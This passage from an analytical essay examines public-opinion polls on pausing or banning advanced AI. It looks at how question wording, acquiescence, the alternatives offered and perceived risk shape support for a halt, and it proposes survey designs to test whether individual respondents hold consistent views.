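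American polls on a pause usually leave out whether other countries would join. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes fun of opponents who treat every proposal for a mutual pause with China as a proposal for the United States to stop alone. Survey respondents could make the same assumption. In Verasight's poll, some supporters of a pause may want it only if China also stops, and some opponents might support it on that condition. A single result for "a pause" doesn't measure how many people are in either group.

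### Expecting AI despite wanting a pause

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports on a September and October 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, 64 percent of whom wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the pollster's full report, shows that 67 percent expected someone to develop superhuman AI, while only 23 percent expected government or technical obstacles to prevent it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 31 percent wanted a pause but expected superhuman AI anyway.

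The pollster calls this "perceived inevitability", but respondents could expect superhuman AI and still believe that a pause would work, because the pause would end once developers had proved safety. Respondents had also just read that several companies intended to build such systems, and that many researchers thought the last step could take only months or weeks. This may have made superhuman AI seem more certain. A clearer sign of pessimism is that half expected companies to develop expert-level AI, which performs as well as skilled professionals, with minimal safeguards.

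The survey also offers a rough test of whether such expectations weaken demand for limits. Bryson Gillette divided respondents by how accurately they identified what AI can already do.

| Knowledge of AI's abilities | Expect superhuman AI | Would never allow it, or only once it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 72% |
| Moderate | 66% | 64% |
| Low | 54% | 49% |

The groups most convinced that superhuman AI was coming also wanted the strictest conditions on it. Knowledge may have caused both, so the table can't rule out that this conviction discouraged support for strict conditions, but any such effect was too weak to reverse the pattern.

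One result does fit the idea that people give up on a pause when they expect AI to arrive anyway. Among people with low knowledge scores, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach in the survey. Among people with high scores, it was not in the top three, and the most popular approach was to regulate AI like pharmaceuticals. However, these are only rankings, so people with high scores may have supported a pause just as often and supported the other policies more.

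Daniel Colson, the AI Policy Institute's executive director, offered a similar explanation for one of its earlier polls. He told TIME that people did not see stopping AI as an option, so they wanted a middle course between a halt and giving the industry free rein. This is plausible, but people who think a halt is undesirable would also choose the middle course.

### Testing the explanation

If doubts about enforcement hold down support for a halt, support should rise when respondents are told that the halt would be enforced or that several countries would join it. No pollster appears to have tested this by describing the same halt to randomly chosen groups with and without a guarantee of enforcement.

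In the seven-country experiment, which came closest to testing shared enforcement, international rules had an advantage of only 2.9 points overall and no clear advantage among Americans. But international rules are not necessarily enforced, and a respondent who expects China to cheat may think they would be weaker than national ones.

International control could also drive some supporters away. In Sargent and colleagues' model, each additional point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI raised the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" by 14 percent, and the odds of choosing private firms by 11 percent. It had no significant effect on support for a multinational partnership. People who fear China most may therefore want an American body to enforce limits, even though such a body would have the least power to make China comply.

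The Australian delay question did guarantee a result, and 80 percent supported a 10-year delay, compared with 67 percent of Americans who supported a pause without a guarantee. The explanation predicts a difference in this direction. But the surveys also differed in country, the length of the halt and whether they gave figures for the risk, so the guarantee may not have contributed to the gap.

A better test would give three random groups the AI Policy Institute's choice between standards and a temporary ban. The first group would read that only the United States would stop, the second that China had promised to stop too, and the third that inspectors could reliably detect cheating in both countries. If the share choosing the ban rose from around 21 percent to 40 percent in the third group, doubts about enforcement would explain much of the ban's weak support. If it stayed near 21 percent,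 most people would have other reasons for preferring standards. The pollster would also have to say that the standards would be enforced just as reliably, because otherwise some people might switch to the ban only because it was the one policy certain to work.

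## How far the wording of questions shapes the answers

All four explanations assume that people have an opinion about AI catastrophe before a pollster asks for it, but some people may not. Few have had to decide whether a 1 percent risk of catastrophe is acceptable, or what should end a pause, yet respondents answer such questions within seconds. If they make up their answers on the spot, the mismatch between their views on risk and on policy may come from the questions rather than from opinions they already held.

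### The case against taking answers at face value

Political scientists have argued about this since 1964, when Converse concluded in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* that much of the American electorate had no meaningful beliefs even on issues that politicians had fought over for years. Interviewers had asked the same people the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had flipped a coin.

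People can change sides for good reasons, but if opinions had been shifting gradually, answers in the third interview should have been closer to those in the second than to those in the first. Converse found that the first interview predicted the third just as well as the second did. This would happen if some people had fixed opinions and everyone else answered at random. A question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power fit that model almost perfectly, while other questions fit it less well. If the model held for a typical question, only about 30 percent of people would have had a real opinion. All of them would have stayed on the same side, and so would half of the other 70 percent, by luck.

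Critics thought this went too far. A 1974 article, *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, used the same interviews and rejected the idea that only 20 to 30 percent of Americans had true attitudes, partly because a person's answers can vary without being random. Christopher Achen, another political scientist, blamed the inconsistent answers on vague questions rather than on people lacking clear views. Converse had anticipated that objection by looking separately at people who had raised an issue unprompted. They answered the same questions about it much more consistently.

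In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1987) asked people what was on their minds as they answered questions about three domestic issues. They interviewed 457 Americans by telephone, and 360 in a second round a month later. Almost everyone, including the least informed, had something relevant to say, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people answer at random. But over the two interviews, about two-thirds raised points on both sides of an issue. Zaller and Feldman concluded that people hold partly conflicting ideas, and that their answer depends on which ones they think of at the time.

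Zaller (1992) developed this into a general theory of public opinion. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, the theory holds that people answer by averaging across the considerations on their minds at that moment, and that recent thoughts come to mind more easily. The wording of a question, the questions before it and recent news can therefore affect the answer. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued that most survey answers don't reflect a true attitude.

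### Mixed feelings about AI

Suppose a nurse hopes that AI will find new medicines but fears that nobody will be able to control it. She might sincerely support a pause when a question mentions loss of control and just as sincerely oppose it when a question mentions cures.

Many Americans seem to see good reasons both to develop superhuman AI and not to. In a 2025 survey that Bryson Gillette ran for the Future of Life Institute, 67 percent called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop it, and 66 percent called the possible extinction of humanity a good reason not to. If everyone answered both questions, at least 33 percent accepted both reasons. Among those who knew most about AI's abilities, the figures were 69 and 79 percent, so at least 48 percent accepted both. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't explain mixed feelings about AI, and learning more about it may give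 people more reasons for both hope and fear.

Converse's account of random answering fits the AI polls less well. People who guess between two options divide evenly, so the number guessing can't be more than twice the number who chose the less popular option. When the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between mandatory standards and no regulation, only 8 percent chose no regulation, so at most 16 percent of the sample could have been guessing. In the choice between standards and a temporary ban, up to 42 percent could have been guessing. If 70 percent had guessed, each option would have received at least 35 percent.

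People without an opinion can pick whichever option sounds sensible instead of guessing, and "safety measures" sounds more sensible to most people than "no regulation". A lopsided result therefore shows that most respondents reacted to the options in the same way, but they may not have thought about the issue before.

### What the 2023 polls found about method

Two older polls by Rethink Priorities, a US think tank, repeated other pollsters' questions with small changes. In April 2023, soon after an open letter had called for a pause on training the most powerful AI models, YouGov found that 58 to 61 percent of Americans supported such a pause, depending on the wording. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, put a similar question to 2,444 adults on April 14. In one version, YouGov had mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders signed the letter. Elsey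 and Moss wrote only that "some" had signed, and added that others disagreed. They estimated support at 51 percent and opposition at 25 percent.

One of YouGov's own versions had also included a short statement of opposition, and 60 percent still supported the pause, so the presence of an opposing view may not fully explain the lower support in Elsey and Moss's survey. Their wording of the opposing view may have been more persuasive, or the samples may have differed, since the two organizations recruited respondents in different ways. Compared with that YouGov version, support in Elsey and Moss's survey was 9 points lower, opposition was 4 points higher, and the share who were neutral or didn't know was 5 points higher. That increase in neutral and "don't know" answers would be expected if the original wording had pushed some undecided people toward yes.

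Similar questions can also produce very different results. In January 2023, Monmouth University found 55 percent in favor of a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Three months later, Elsey and Moss used nearly the same wording and found 70 percent in favor. In the Monmouth poll, 9 percent expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 48 percent in the Elsey and Moss survey. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile machines, and Elsey and Moss offered more answer options between the extremes.

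Answers about extinction varied even more. YouGov set no time limit, and 44 percent of its respondents thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. Elsey and Moss asked about specific periods, and 9 percent of their respondents thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22 percent within 50 years. In Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters polled in 2026 called extinction by AI likely. That is lower than YouGov's figure but higher than both of Elsey and Moss's, so whether belief in extinction appears to have risen or fallen since 2023 depends on which earlier figure is used for comparison.

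In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked how likely extinction was on a verbal scale, and an estimated 66 percent of Americans called it "not at all likely". In June, it instead asked 2,407 people for the percentage probability of extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15 percent and the mean was 26 percent. The most common answer was about 1 percent, and an estimated 13 percent of people would have said exactly zero.

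These answers are partly consistent. Someone who thinks the probability is 1 percent could reasonably call it "not at all likely", and the June question covered a longer period. But half of the population gave a probability of 15 percent or more, while only 34 percent had chosen anything above "not at all likely". So at least 16 percent of people must have moved from "not at all likely" on one scale to 15 percent or higher on the other, unless the longer period or two months of news changed their minds. Some may have answered "50 percent" to mean they had no idea.

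The choice of scale can therefore determine whether people seem to think the risk is higher than they would tolerate. When asked for percentages, most Americans in 2023 put the danger well above 1 percent, a risk that about half of the Australians in Noetel's survey would not accept. But two-thirds saw hardly any danger when they answered on the verbal scale. The results don't show which of these judgments guided their views on policy.

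Changing the question format made almost no difference in another part of the June survey. Respondents read a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fifty-nine percent said they agreed with it, and 58 percent said they supported it when the question used "support" and "oppose" instead. The same people answered both versions, in random order, so some may have tried to give consistent answers.

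### How much agreement comes from acquiescence

In the Bryson Gillette survey, 52 percent of people who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development. An even larger share of that group supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. Acquiescence could easily produce such answers when a survey presents one policy after another.

A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey makes it possible to estimate the size of the effect. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, questioned 2,519 adults in October 2025, and some of their statements came in opposite pairs:

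| Using AI in science and technology will… | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| make life better for the average person | 45.4% | 28.7% | 25.9% |
| make life worse for the average person | 34.9% | 30.4% | 34.6% |

If people had treated the two statements as exact opposites, the share agreeing with each would have matched the share disagreeing with the other. Instead, agreement with the first was about 11 points higher than disagreement with the second, and agreement with the second was 9 points higher than disagreement with the first. This would happen if a tenth of the sample agreed with both statements regardless of their content. It would also happen if some people thought AI would improve life in some ways and worsen it in others, so 10 percent is probably an upper estimate of how many agreed regardless of content for this pair.

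An effect of that size would not overturn the strongest result in favor of a halt, in which 82 percent agreed with the AI Policy Institute's statement on smarter-than-human AI. If a tenth of the sample had agreed automatically, the rest would still have split 72 to 8 in favor. Acquiescence may be stronger when a statement concerns an unfamiliar policy, but it would have to be several times as strong to remove that majority.

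When Eom and colleagues asked whether it is wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits, 26.5 percent of respondents agreed, 49.5 percent disagreed and 24 percent did neither. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey states, would have raised agreement, so the true share who think creating AI is wrong may be even smaller. When asked whether it would be irresponsible not to create AI, given its potential benefits, 35.6 percent agreed, 33.8 percent disagreed and 30.6 percent did neither. That even split could reflect real disagreement or a lack of firm views.

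Less than two weeks before this survey, 64 percent of the Future of Life Institute's respondents had opposed creating superhuman AI, at least until it was safe. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent said never and 34 percent said only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled. Eom and colleagues, however, had described AI to respondents with examples such as self-driving cars and apps that recommend music. People can approve of creating these and still want to stop companies from building a machine that outperforms humans at everything, so either survey alone could give the false impression that the public accepts or rejects AI as a whole.

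Researchers can reduce acquiescence by including statements that point the other way, but only if they balance the two kinds. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* measured support for slowing down AI with three items on a scale from 1 to 7. Two favored a slowdown and one opposed it, so the researchers reversed the scores for that item. A person who strongly agreed with all three would score 7, 7 and 1, for an average of 5, and count as a mild supporter. The paper's measure of support for bans had no opposing item, so a person who strongly agreed with every statement would get the maximum score.

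### The alternative and the sponsor

Pollsters have asked about a halt in several formats since 2025. Some of the polls' sponsors also campaign on AI. The Future of Life Institute released its poll with an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute has published results alongside the AI Policy Network's call for AI legislation, for example in *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*. Data for Progress supports progressive causes in general, Verasight is a commercial survey company, and Quinnipiac is a university.

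| Sponsor or pollster | Measure | Format | Alternative offered | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 2025 | Pause until stronger regulations exist | Single proposal | None | 67% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Pause until safety is proven | Single proposal | None | Just under two-thirds |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | No superhuman AI, ever or until it is safe | Several options | Normal or rapid development, among others | 64% |
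| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | Agree or disagree | None | 82% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Temporary ban | Forced choice | No regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Temporary ban | Forced choice | Mandatory standards | 21% |
| Data for Progress, 2026 | Pause, plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | Single proposal | None | 68% |
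| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated | Four options | Slowing down, among others | 30% |

In the AI Policy Institute's two forced-choice questions, changing the alternative changed support for the same ban by 42 points. Campaigners' polls did not show more support for a halt than other polls in the same format. Among the three polls that asked about a pause without an alternative, the Future of Life Institute's found the least support. When respondents could choose a milder policy, the AI Policy Institute found 9 points less support for a halt than Quinnipiac did. These comparisons involve only a few polls with different wordings, but they give no sign that a poll's sponsor affects the results nearly as much as the alternative it offers.

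A sponsor's interests can also be more specific than being for or against AI. The AI Policy Institute publishes its polls to support legislation, and it named dangers that mandatory standards would prevent but named none when describing the ban. In Zaller's terms, it gave respondents a reason to want only the standards. That difference may explain some of the 45-point lead, which a pollster could test by adding the same dangers to the description of the ban.

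Sponsors have more freedom in how they present results. When the Future of Life Institute released its poll, its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. That figure included everyone except the 5 percent who supported fast, unregulated development. Bryson Gillette counted 16 percent of adults as accepting the continued development of superhuman AI under current conditions, and another 16 percent as ambiguous.

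Answers to questions about pace also depend on the options offered. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports on a 2025 Axios Harris poll in which 77 percent wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23 percent favored rapid progress. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, the split was 80 to 20. Neither sponsor campaigns on AI, but both questions lacked an option for people who thought the current pace was fine. AP-NORC offered that option, and a smaller majority, 64 percent, chose "too fast."

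In 2023, the difference was larger. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49 percent of respondents thought AI development was too fast and 30 percent thought the pace was fine, while the AI Policy Institute found 72 percent in favor of slowing down. Here the campaigning sponsor did get the higher figure, but it also asked a different question. When the institute gave respondents more detail, the share who wanted to speed up rose from 8 to 15 percent, and the share who wanted to slow down stayed at 72 percent.

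### Whether arguments would change the answers

The best way to test how firm opinions are would be to give randomly chosen groups different arguments for and against the same pause. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. An experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) varied whether a hypothetical AI project had safeguards, but respondents had to imagine that the AI involved had feelings. The Harvard event survey measured opinions before and after a discussion of existential risk but had no comparison group.

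In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people study balanced material, question experts and discuss the subject before they answer. No deliberative poll appears to have covered an AI pause. The Program for Public Consultation came closest with a 2025 survey that had respondents consider the argument that regulation could harm innovation. Many found the argument persuasive, but majorities in both parties still favored all five domestic AI regulations and a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. This is good evidence that people still support rules after considering a strong objection. But none of the proposals was a pause, which would delay innovation more.

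Objections may carry more weight when they involve a rival country. The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards, after telling them that critics feared foreign influence and unrestricted development in China. Fifty-five percent were in favor and 26 percent against, the lowest support for any of its proposals that came with arguments on both sides. Among Republicans, support was 49 percent. The institute had no version of the question that left out China, so it is unknown how many people the argument persuaded.

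### The order of preferences

Levels of support vary from poll to poll, but people rank the policies in much the same order. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Democrats, Republicans and independents all preferred standards to a temporary ban, and a ban to no regulation. Quinnipiac's respondents preferred slowing down to stopping. Bryson Gillette listed the most popular approaches in 27 overlapping groups, defined by traits such as party, income, education and use of AI. Some form of regulation came first in every group, and an immediate pause was among the top three in only seven.

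Lundgren and Tallberg found a similar pattern in their seven-country experiment. Respondents read about both the benefits and the risks of AI before choosing between proposals, and they saw the three policy areas in random order. Respondents on both the political left and right preferred safety over innovation. This preference was clear in every country except China, where it was too small to rule out chance.

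The 42-point difference between the AI Policy Institute's two questions is not a sign of weak opinions, because anyone who ranks a ban between standards and no regulation will choose the ban in one question and reject it in the other. Better evidence for the skeptics comes from nearly identical questions that got different answers, such as those in the two polls on an agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration.

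People without firm opinions could still rank policies in a regular order if they choose whatever looks like a compromise. Standards were the middle policy in the AI Policy Institute's survey, and slowing down lies between carrying on and stopping. But the institute's respondents also preferred required safety reviews to voluntary ones, and that question had no middle option, so a preference for compromise can't explain the support for binding rules. It may explain some of the preference for standards over a ban. Pollsters could test this by adding a stricter option, such as a permanent ban, and seeing whether more people then choose the temporary ban.

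Rewording a question is also more likely to close a small lead than a large one. About 35 percent of respondents would have to switch for no regulation to tie with standards, far more than any rewording is likely to achieve. A temporary ban would need 22 or 23 percent to switch, about as many as changed their answer on the Iraq war when Pew mentioned thousands of casualties in its question. A pollster who told voters that standards might fail could perhaps produce a tie. Wording could therefore affect whether a majority appears to favor a halt, but it can't explain why so few people want AI companies to operate without rules.

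None of these totals meets Converse's test, because a percentage can stay stable while people change sides in both directions. Many people could have changed sides between the Verasight and Data for Progress polls, for example, despite the nearly identical results. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares answers to the same questions in surveys from February–March and June–July 2026, but its tables also give only totals. To find out how many people have a settled view of AI, researchers would have to interview the same people more than once and count how many changed sides.

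## Whether the same people reject the risk and want a halt

Attitude consistency is the degree to which one person's answers on risk and on policy fit together. To measure it, researchers have to ask the same people about both, because national totals can't show whether individuals contradict themselves. If most people refuse even a small risk of AI catastrophe and only a minority wants a halt, many people may hold conflicting views. But their views may also be consistent, given what else they believe.

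### How far two percentages can overlap

Two percentages from one survey set limits on how many people can hold both views. Suppose that among 100 people, 73 are worried and 30 want a halt. At most 30 can be both, because only 30 want a halt. At least 3 must be both, because only 27 people are not worried and the other 3 supporters of a halt have to come from the 73. In general, if shares A and B of a sample hold two views:

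max(0, A + B − 1) ≤ share holding both ≤ min(A, B)

The numbers in the example come from the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, in which 73 percent of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 30 percent wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate safety. Between 3 and 30 percent of the sample therefore held both views, and at least 43 percent were concerned but did not choose a stop. Another 47 percent wanted companies to slow down. That brings the share who wanted a slowdown or a stop to 77 percent, so at least 50 percent of the sample were concerned and wanted one or the other. Most of the concerned respondents therefore wanted companies to slow down or stop, but fewer than half of them wanted a stop.

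The limits are less informative about the 38 percent who were very concerned. Anywhere from none to 30 percent of the sample could have been both very concerned and in favor of stopping. A table of the answers on pace by level of concern would give the exact figure.

Even if everyone who wanted a stop was also concerned, 59 percent of the concerned would still have chosen something else. Concern may be almost necessary for wanting a stop, but not enough on its own.

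Being concerned about a risk is also different from refusing to accept it, and concern doesn't closely follow perceived probability. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 62 percent of American adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the possible end of the human race, compared with 29 percent of those aged 65 and older. The age groups differed less in how likely they thought that outcome was.

In the Australian SARA survey, which did ask about tolerance, about half of respondents refused a 1 percent risk, and 80 percent supported the 10-year delay. If everyone answered both questions, between 30 and 50 percent of the sample held both views, so at least about three in five of those who refused the risk also supported the delay. The two views match much more closely than in the American poll, but the Australian question described waiting as certain to work.

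### When a halt is worth its cost

A simple rule shows what else a person has to believe before refusing a risk leads to supporting a halt. Let p0 be the probability of catastrophe the person expects without a halt, and p1 the probability they expect with one. L is how bad they think the catastrophe would be, and C is what they think the halt would cost, in the same units. The halt is worth its cost if:

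(p0 − p1) × L > C

Suppose Ruth and Daniel both tell a pollster that no risk of AI catastrophe is acceptable. Both think the harm from a catastrophe (L) would be 100 times the harm from a halt (C), which would delay medicines and reduce income. A halt is then worthwhile to them if it cuts the risk by more than 1 percentage point. Ruth thinks the risk is 5 percent and Daniel thinks it is 1 in 100,000, so only Ruth could find a halt worthwhile.

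| | Ruth, if the halt works well | Ruth, if she expects rivals to continue | Daniel, if the halt works perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without a halt (p0) | 5% | 5% | 0.001% |
| Risk with a halt (p1) | 2% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Benefit of the halt | 3 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Cost of the halt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Worth its cost? | Yes | No | No |

Daniel can dread a catastrophe as much as Ruth does and still consistently oppose the halt, because he would get only a thousandth of the benefit he would be making sacrifices for. Ruth's support for the halt depends on whether she thinks other countries would stop.

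A milder policy could change Ruth's answer again. Suppose she thinks mandatory standards would cut the risk to 2.5 percent at a quarter of the cost of a halt. The standards are worth 2.5 − 0.25 = 2.25 to her, and a halt that works well is worth 3 − 1 = 2. She would choose standards over a halt, and a halt over no regulation, without changing any of her beliefs between questions. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll ranked the three policies in the same order.

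Questions about tolerance mainly provide information about L. A person who refuses a 1 percent risk for some benefit implies that a catastrophe would be at least 100 times as bad as the benefit is good. Someone who accepts a 10-year delay to cut the risk by 4.5 points implies that a catastrophe would be at least 22 times as bad as the delay. Neither answer shows what risk the person perceives or what they think a real halt would achieve.

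Under the rule, opposing a halt does contradict "no risk is acceptable" if the respondent means that no benefit, however large, could justify any risk. L is then infinite, and even Daniel should support a halt that removes a 1-in-100,000 chance of disaster. He could consistently oppose it only if he thought the halt would do nothing or would make a catastrophe more likely, for instance by letting a less careful country take the lead. But few people live by such a principle. Someone who calls any risk of a fatal car crash unacceptable probably still drives to work.

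### People who see no risk of extinction

In October 2025, Roy Morgan asked Australians whether AI presented a risk of human extinction in the next two decades, and 75 percent said no. Belief in the risk was highest among people aged 25 to 34, at 32 percent, and lowest among those 65 and older, at 21 percent. At least two-thirds said no in every age group and state.

If the people in the SARA survey held the same views, then by the overlap rule at least 25 percent of Australians would both refuse a 1 percent risk and see no risk of extinction, and at least 55 percent would support the 10-year delay while seeing no such risk. The second group would have little reason to back a real delay.

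These figures are rough because they combine two samples, and some people who answered no to Roy Morgan may still expect a lesser or later catastrophe. The poll also required a yes or a no, so someone who put the risk at 1 percent could have given either answer. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 surveys, many more people dismissed extinction on a verbal scale than in percentages, which suggests that a yes-or-no question could make the public look more confident than it is.

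### People who see more danger want stricter policies

Researchers have to compare individuals to find out whether views on risk and policy go together. Justin Bullock and four colleagues did so in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), using a survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023. They measured perceived risk as average agreement, from 1 to 7, with one statement that AI is likely to cause human extinction and three that robots or AI may harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations. They measured support for bans with three more statements, about AI smarter than humans, data centers large enough to train it, and the development of sentient AI.

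Perceived risk correlated at 0.64 with support for bans and 0.60 with support for slowing down, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.64 means that about 72 percent of people are above average on both perceived risk and support for bans or below average on both, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

The relationship remained strong after the researchers adjusted for trust, age, sex, education, income, ethnicity, politics and exposure to AI. A person who scored one point higher on perceived risk typically scored about 0.6 points higher on support for bans and 0.5 points higher on support for slowing down. Perceived risk and these other factors together accounted for 46 percent of the variation in support for each policy.

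Most people can't have been answering at random, because random answers would not produce correlations this high. But acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, could account for part of the correlation between perceived risk and support for bans, since all the statements about risk and bans were worded in the same direction. Perceived risk had a somewhat weaker correlation with the slowdown measure, which included a statement worded in the opposite direction.

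The risk measure also covers much more than catastrophe. Average agreement was 3.9 for extinction, just below the midpoint of the scale, and 5.1 for harm to future generations. Someone who expected AI to ruin their grandchildren's job prospects but not to kill anyone could have scored well above the midpoint.

Average support was 4.8 for slowing down and 4.7 for bans, and people who favored one tended to favor the other. People who saw more danger supported both more strongly. But respondents didn't have to choose between policies, so the survey can't show whether these people would have chosen a ban over mandatory standards.

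### Trust in those who would enforce the rules

The same survey offers some evidence that doubts about enforcement hold down support for limits. Its measure of trust in government included whether people thought governments could enforce rules on AI development. People who scored higher on this measure were more supportive of both slowdowns and bans, with the other characteristics held constant.

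The effect was small, however. A difference of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) in trust in government predicted a difference of about a quarter of a point in support for slowing down and a fifth of a point in support for bans. The same difference in perceived risk had three times as large an effect on support for slowing down and five times as large an effect on support for bans. Without adjustment, trust in government had almost no relationship to support for either policy. People who trusted the government also tended to trust AI companies and AI itself, and those kinds of trust went with less support for limits.

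Distrust of companies seems to matter mostly because distrustful people see more danger. People who trusted companies more were less supportive of bans, but that difference disappeared after accounting for perceived risk. The difference in support for slowing down shrank by about half.

### Fear and strictness in Germany

A German survey suggests that fear of AI is more closely related to how strict people want the rules to be than to whether they want rules at all. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analyzed telephone interviews with 1,506 people aged 14 and over, whom a polling firm selected at random for the German government in June 2023. They used a Bayesian network, a statistical model that shows which answers help predict others and estimates the probability of each answer given those linked to it.

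About 90 percent of the sample wanted legal requirements for AI, whether or not they were afraid of it. The network's figures imply support of about 91 percent among people who strongly feared that AI would become uncontrollable and 88 percent among those who strongly rejected that fear. Support differed more by political preference, at 94 percent among left-leaning voters and 88 percent among right-leaning ones.

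Support for regulating AI by law varied little with fear of uncontrollable AI, but opinions on the European Union's planned AI rules varied much more. Among people who strongly held this fear, 48 percent thought the rules were not strict enough, compared with 17 percent of those who strongly rejected it.

The paper's summary figures make the contrast look even larger. It reports that fear of uncontrollable AI explained 87.7 percent of the variance in opinions of the EU rules but 0.4 percent of the variance in support for legal requirements. The 87.7 percent probably describes variation in the model's predictions. It can't describe variation between individuals, because the probabilities in the paper imply that fear explains less than a tenth of that.

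Only 23 percent of the sample had heard of the EU rules, so many of the people who called them too weak were judging something new to them and may have been expressing a general wish for strict rules. The survey had no question about a pause, so it can't show whether the most fearful Germans would have supported one.

### Voters compared with AI researchers

One older study came close to measuring most of the rule in the same people. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 396 US registered voters and 118 AI experts in October 2023. For each of 18 dangers, including extinction, civilizational collapse and an AI takeover of governments, respondents estimated the likelihood within a decade or two and rated the impact from negligible to catastrophic. These answers correspond to p0 and L. Respondents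 then chose whether to accelerate AI progress, maintain its pace, slow it down or pause it indefinitely.

Voters and experts both considered catastrophes such as extinction less likely than economic or ethical harms but more damaging. Voters thought the dangers were more likely and more damaging than experts did, and they preferred a slower pace. The rule predicts this difference, since people with higher estimates of p0 and L have more to gain from slowing down.

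But a difference between groups doesn't show that the individuals who saw the most danger wanted the slowest pace. Voters may have wanted to slow down because, unlike AI researchers, they don't depend on progress in AI for their careers. The published analysis doesn't compare each person's risk ratings with their choice of pace. Other researchers could make that comparison because Gruetzemacher and colleagues released the anonymized answers.

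The order of the questions could also have raised support for slowing down, because all respondents rated 18 ways AI might harm society, and no matching list of benefits, before choosing a pace. The survey didn't ask what respondents thought a pause would achieve or what its downsides would be, so p1 and C are missing.

### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

Following the same people over time can show whether their views on risk and priorities move together. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* did this over one evening in March 2026, when about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, coauthor of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for about 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. Soares and Kestin wrote the paper, so Soares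 helped evaluate his own talk.

They matched the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk | 50% | 70% |
| Mean estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The median estimate rose by 20 points, partly because people chose from ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Sixty-one percent of people didn't change their estimate. Nine of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

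Agreement that the risk should be a global priority was so high before the talk that it could hardly rise. People also didn't have to think the risk was high to agree. Before the talk, 43 percent of the group put the risk below 40 percent, and agreement was high enough that at least 36 percent of the group must have done so and still called it a global priority.

The audience was self-selected, so its estimates are weak evidence about the public. The results also can't show how much of the change the arguments caused, because some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, and 40 people who answered the first survey did not complete the second.

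The event showed that an hour of discussion can change perceived probability, especially among newcomers. The survey had no question about a pause or any other policy, so it is unknown whether policy views would change too.

### What a correlation leaves open

There are three possible reasons why people who see more danger in AI would also want stricter policies. Fear may lead them to support limits. Opposing AI for another reason could also lead people to see more danger in it. For example, an illustrator who signs a petition against AI because it threatens her work may start to read about other dangers and come to believe in them. Or a general dislike of new technology could make a person see more risk and want more bans, with neither view affecting the other.

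In the German results, people who feared uncontrollable AI were more likely to call the EU rules too weak. Fear may make the existing rules look inadequate, or believing the rules are inadequate may make AI more frightening, and the results fit either explanation. Bullock and his colleagues likewise cautioned that their data could not test cause and effect.

A correlation also doesn't measure how many people want a halt. If every American's support for a ban fell by 20 points, the people who saw the most danger would still support it most, and the correlation would be unchanged. The correlation can therefore be strong even if most people reject a halt, as the Quinnipiac figures also show.

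### The study that would settle it

To test individual consistency, a pollster would have to ask the same people for every part of the rule, and then have them choose a policy:

| Question for each person | What it measures |
|---|---|
| What is the highest probability of catastrophe you would accept in return for AI's benefits? | Stated risk tolerance |
| How likely is a catastrophe if development continues as now? | Perceived probability (p0) |
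| How likely would it be if only the United States paused, and if China paused too? | Expected effect of a pause (p1) and doubts about rivals |
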